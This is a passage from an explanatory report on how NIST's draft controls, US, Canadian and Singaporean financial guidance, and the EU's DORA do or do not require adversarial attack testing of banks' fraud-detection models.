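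Used together, attacks and proofs give upper and lower limits on a network's robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test inputs correctly, an attack fools it on 200 of them, and a proof guarantees its answers on 650 others. Its robust accuracy on these inputs is between 65 and 80 per cent, with 150 cases unresolved. A client who saw only the attack result might assume it was 80 per cent.

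The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. It covers neural networks, but many fraud models are decision trees. A guarantee that covers changes of up to £20 does not protect a bank from a thief who reduces a payment by £200.

### NIST's draft controls

NIST's January 2026 draft for predictive AI adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to two examples: predicting when equipment needs maintenance and screening job applicants. In the second example, the applicant is an obvious attacker, because they can write a CV to get a high score from the model.

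The NIST draft comes closest to requiring attacks in its section on quality measures. NIST suggests that these measures can include benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, and does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss the targets the organisations have set. An organisation that chose such a benchmark would have to run some attacks to measure resilience, but it could set an easy target or choose a different measure.

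The draft also lists two penetration-testing controls as possible additions but doesn't explain how they would apply to a model. A security team could satisfy an ordinary penetration-testing control by breaking into the server that runs the model, without trying to fool the model. NIST's general catalogue has a separate control for using an independent testing team, but the draft doesn't list it.

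NIST's controls are voluntary. NIST planned to publish a full draft for predictive AI by the end of June 2026 and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest item on predictive AI on NIST's project page. Meanwhile, NIST has turned to agents in the new draft of its attack taxonomy, published in November (NIST, 2026).

### Bank rules

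US regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers predictive AI but excludes generative AI and agents. The regulators say that the guidance is not enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

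Under the guidance, banks should test whether a model performs as intended. They might try the model on data from a different period, or compare its predictions with what later happened. These checks can reveal that a fraud model has become less accurate, but they can't show how it would respond to an attack nobody has tried yet. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically. An attack test would fit this description well, but a bank can choose another method and use its own staff. For models bought from a vendor, the guidance allows either internal or outside parties to do the checks.

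The guidance's definition of a model excludes systems that only apply fixed rules. A review limited to models might therefore skip the invented bank's rules engine, which stopped most of the realistic payments that got past its fraud model.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for AI. The framework mentions fraud detection as one use, but the OCC (2026) says it is more relevant to generative AI and agents, and applies the principles in the April guidance to predictive models.

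Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, has taken a similar approach in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Each institution must keep a list of models that carry more than negligible risk, including vendors' models, and give each a risk rating. The rating can reflect possible security and financial harm, and models with higher ratings need more thorough and frequent review. A bank that gives its fraud model a high rating would have good reason to buy an attack test. The guideline also calls for reviewers to be independent and objective, but they can be a unit within the bank.

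Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The parts on oversight apply from October 2027, and the parts on controls over a model's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that institutions can tailor their approach to their own risks.

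The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which isn't specifically about AI, imposes the strongest duty to run attacks. It requires selected major financial firms to have testers attack their live systems, normally at least every three years. The largest eurozone banks must use outside testers every time, and other firms must do so at least every third time. The tests cover systems that support important functions, which could include fraud detection. But testers who can steal an employee's password may never attack the fraud model, so a bank can complete the test without learning whether a thief could fool the model. A bank that wants to find out can ask for the model to be one of the targets.
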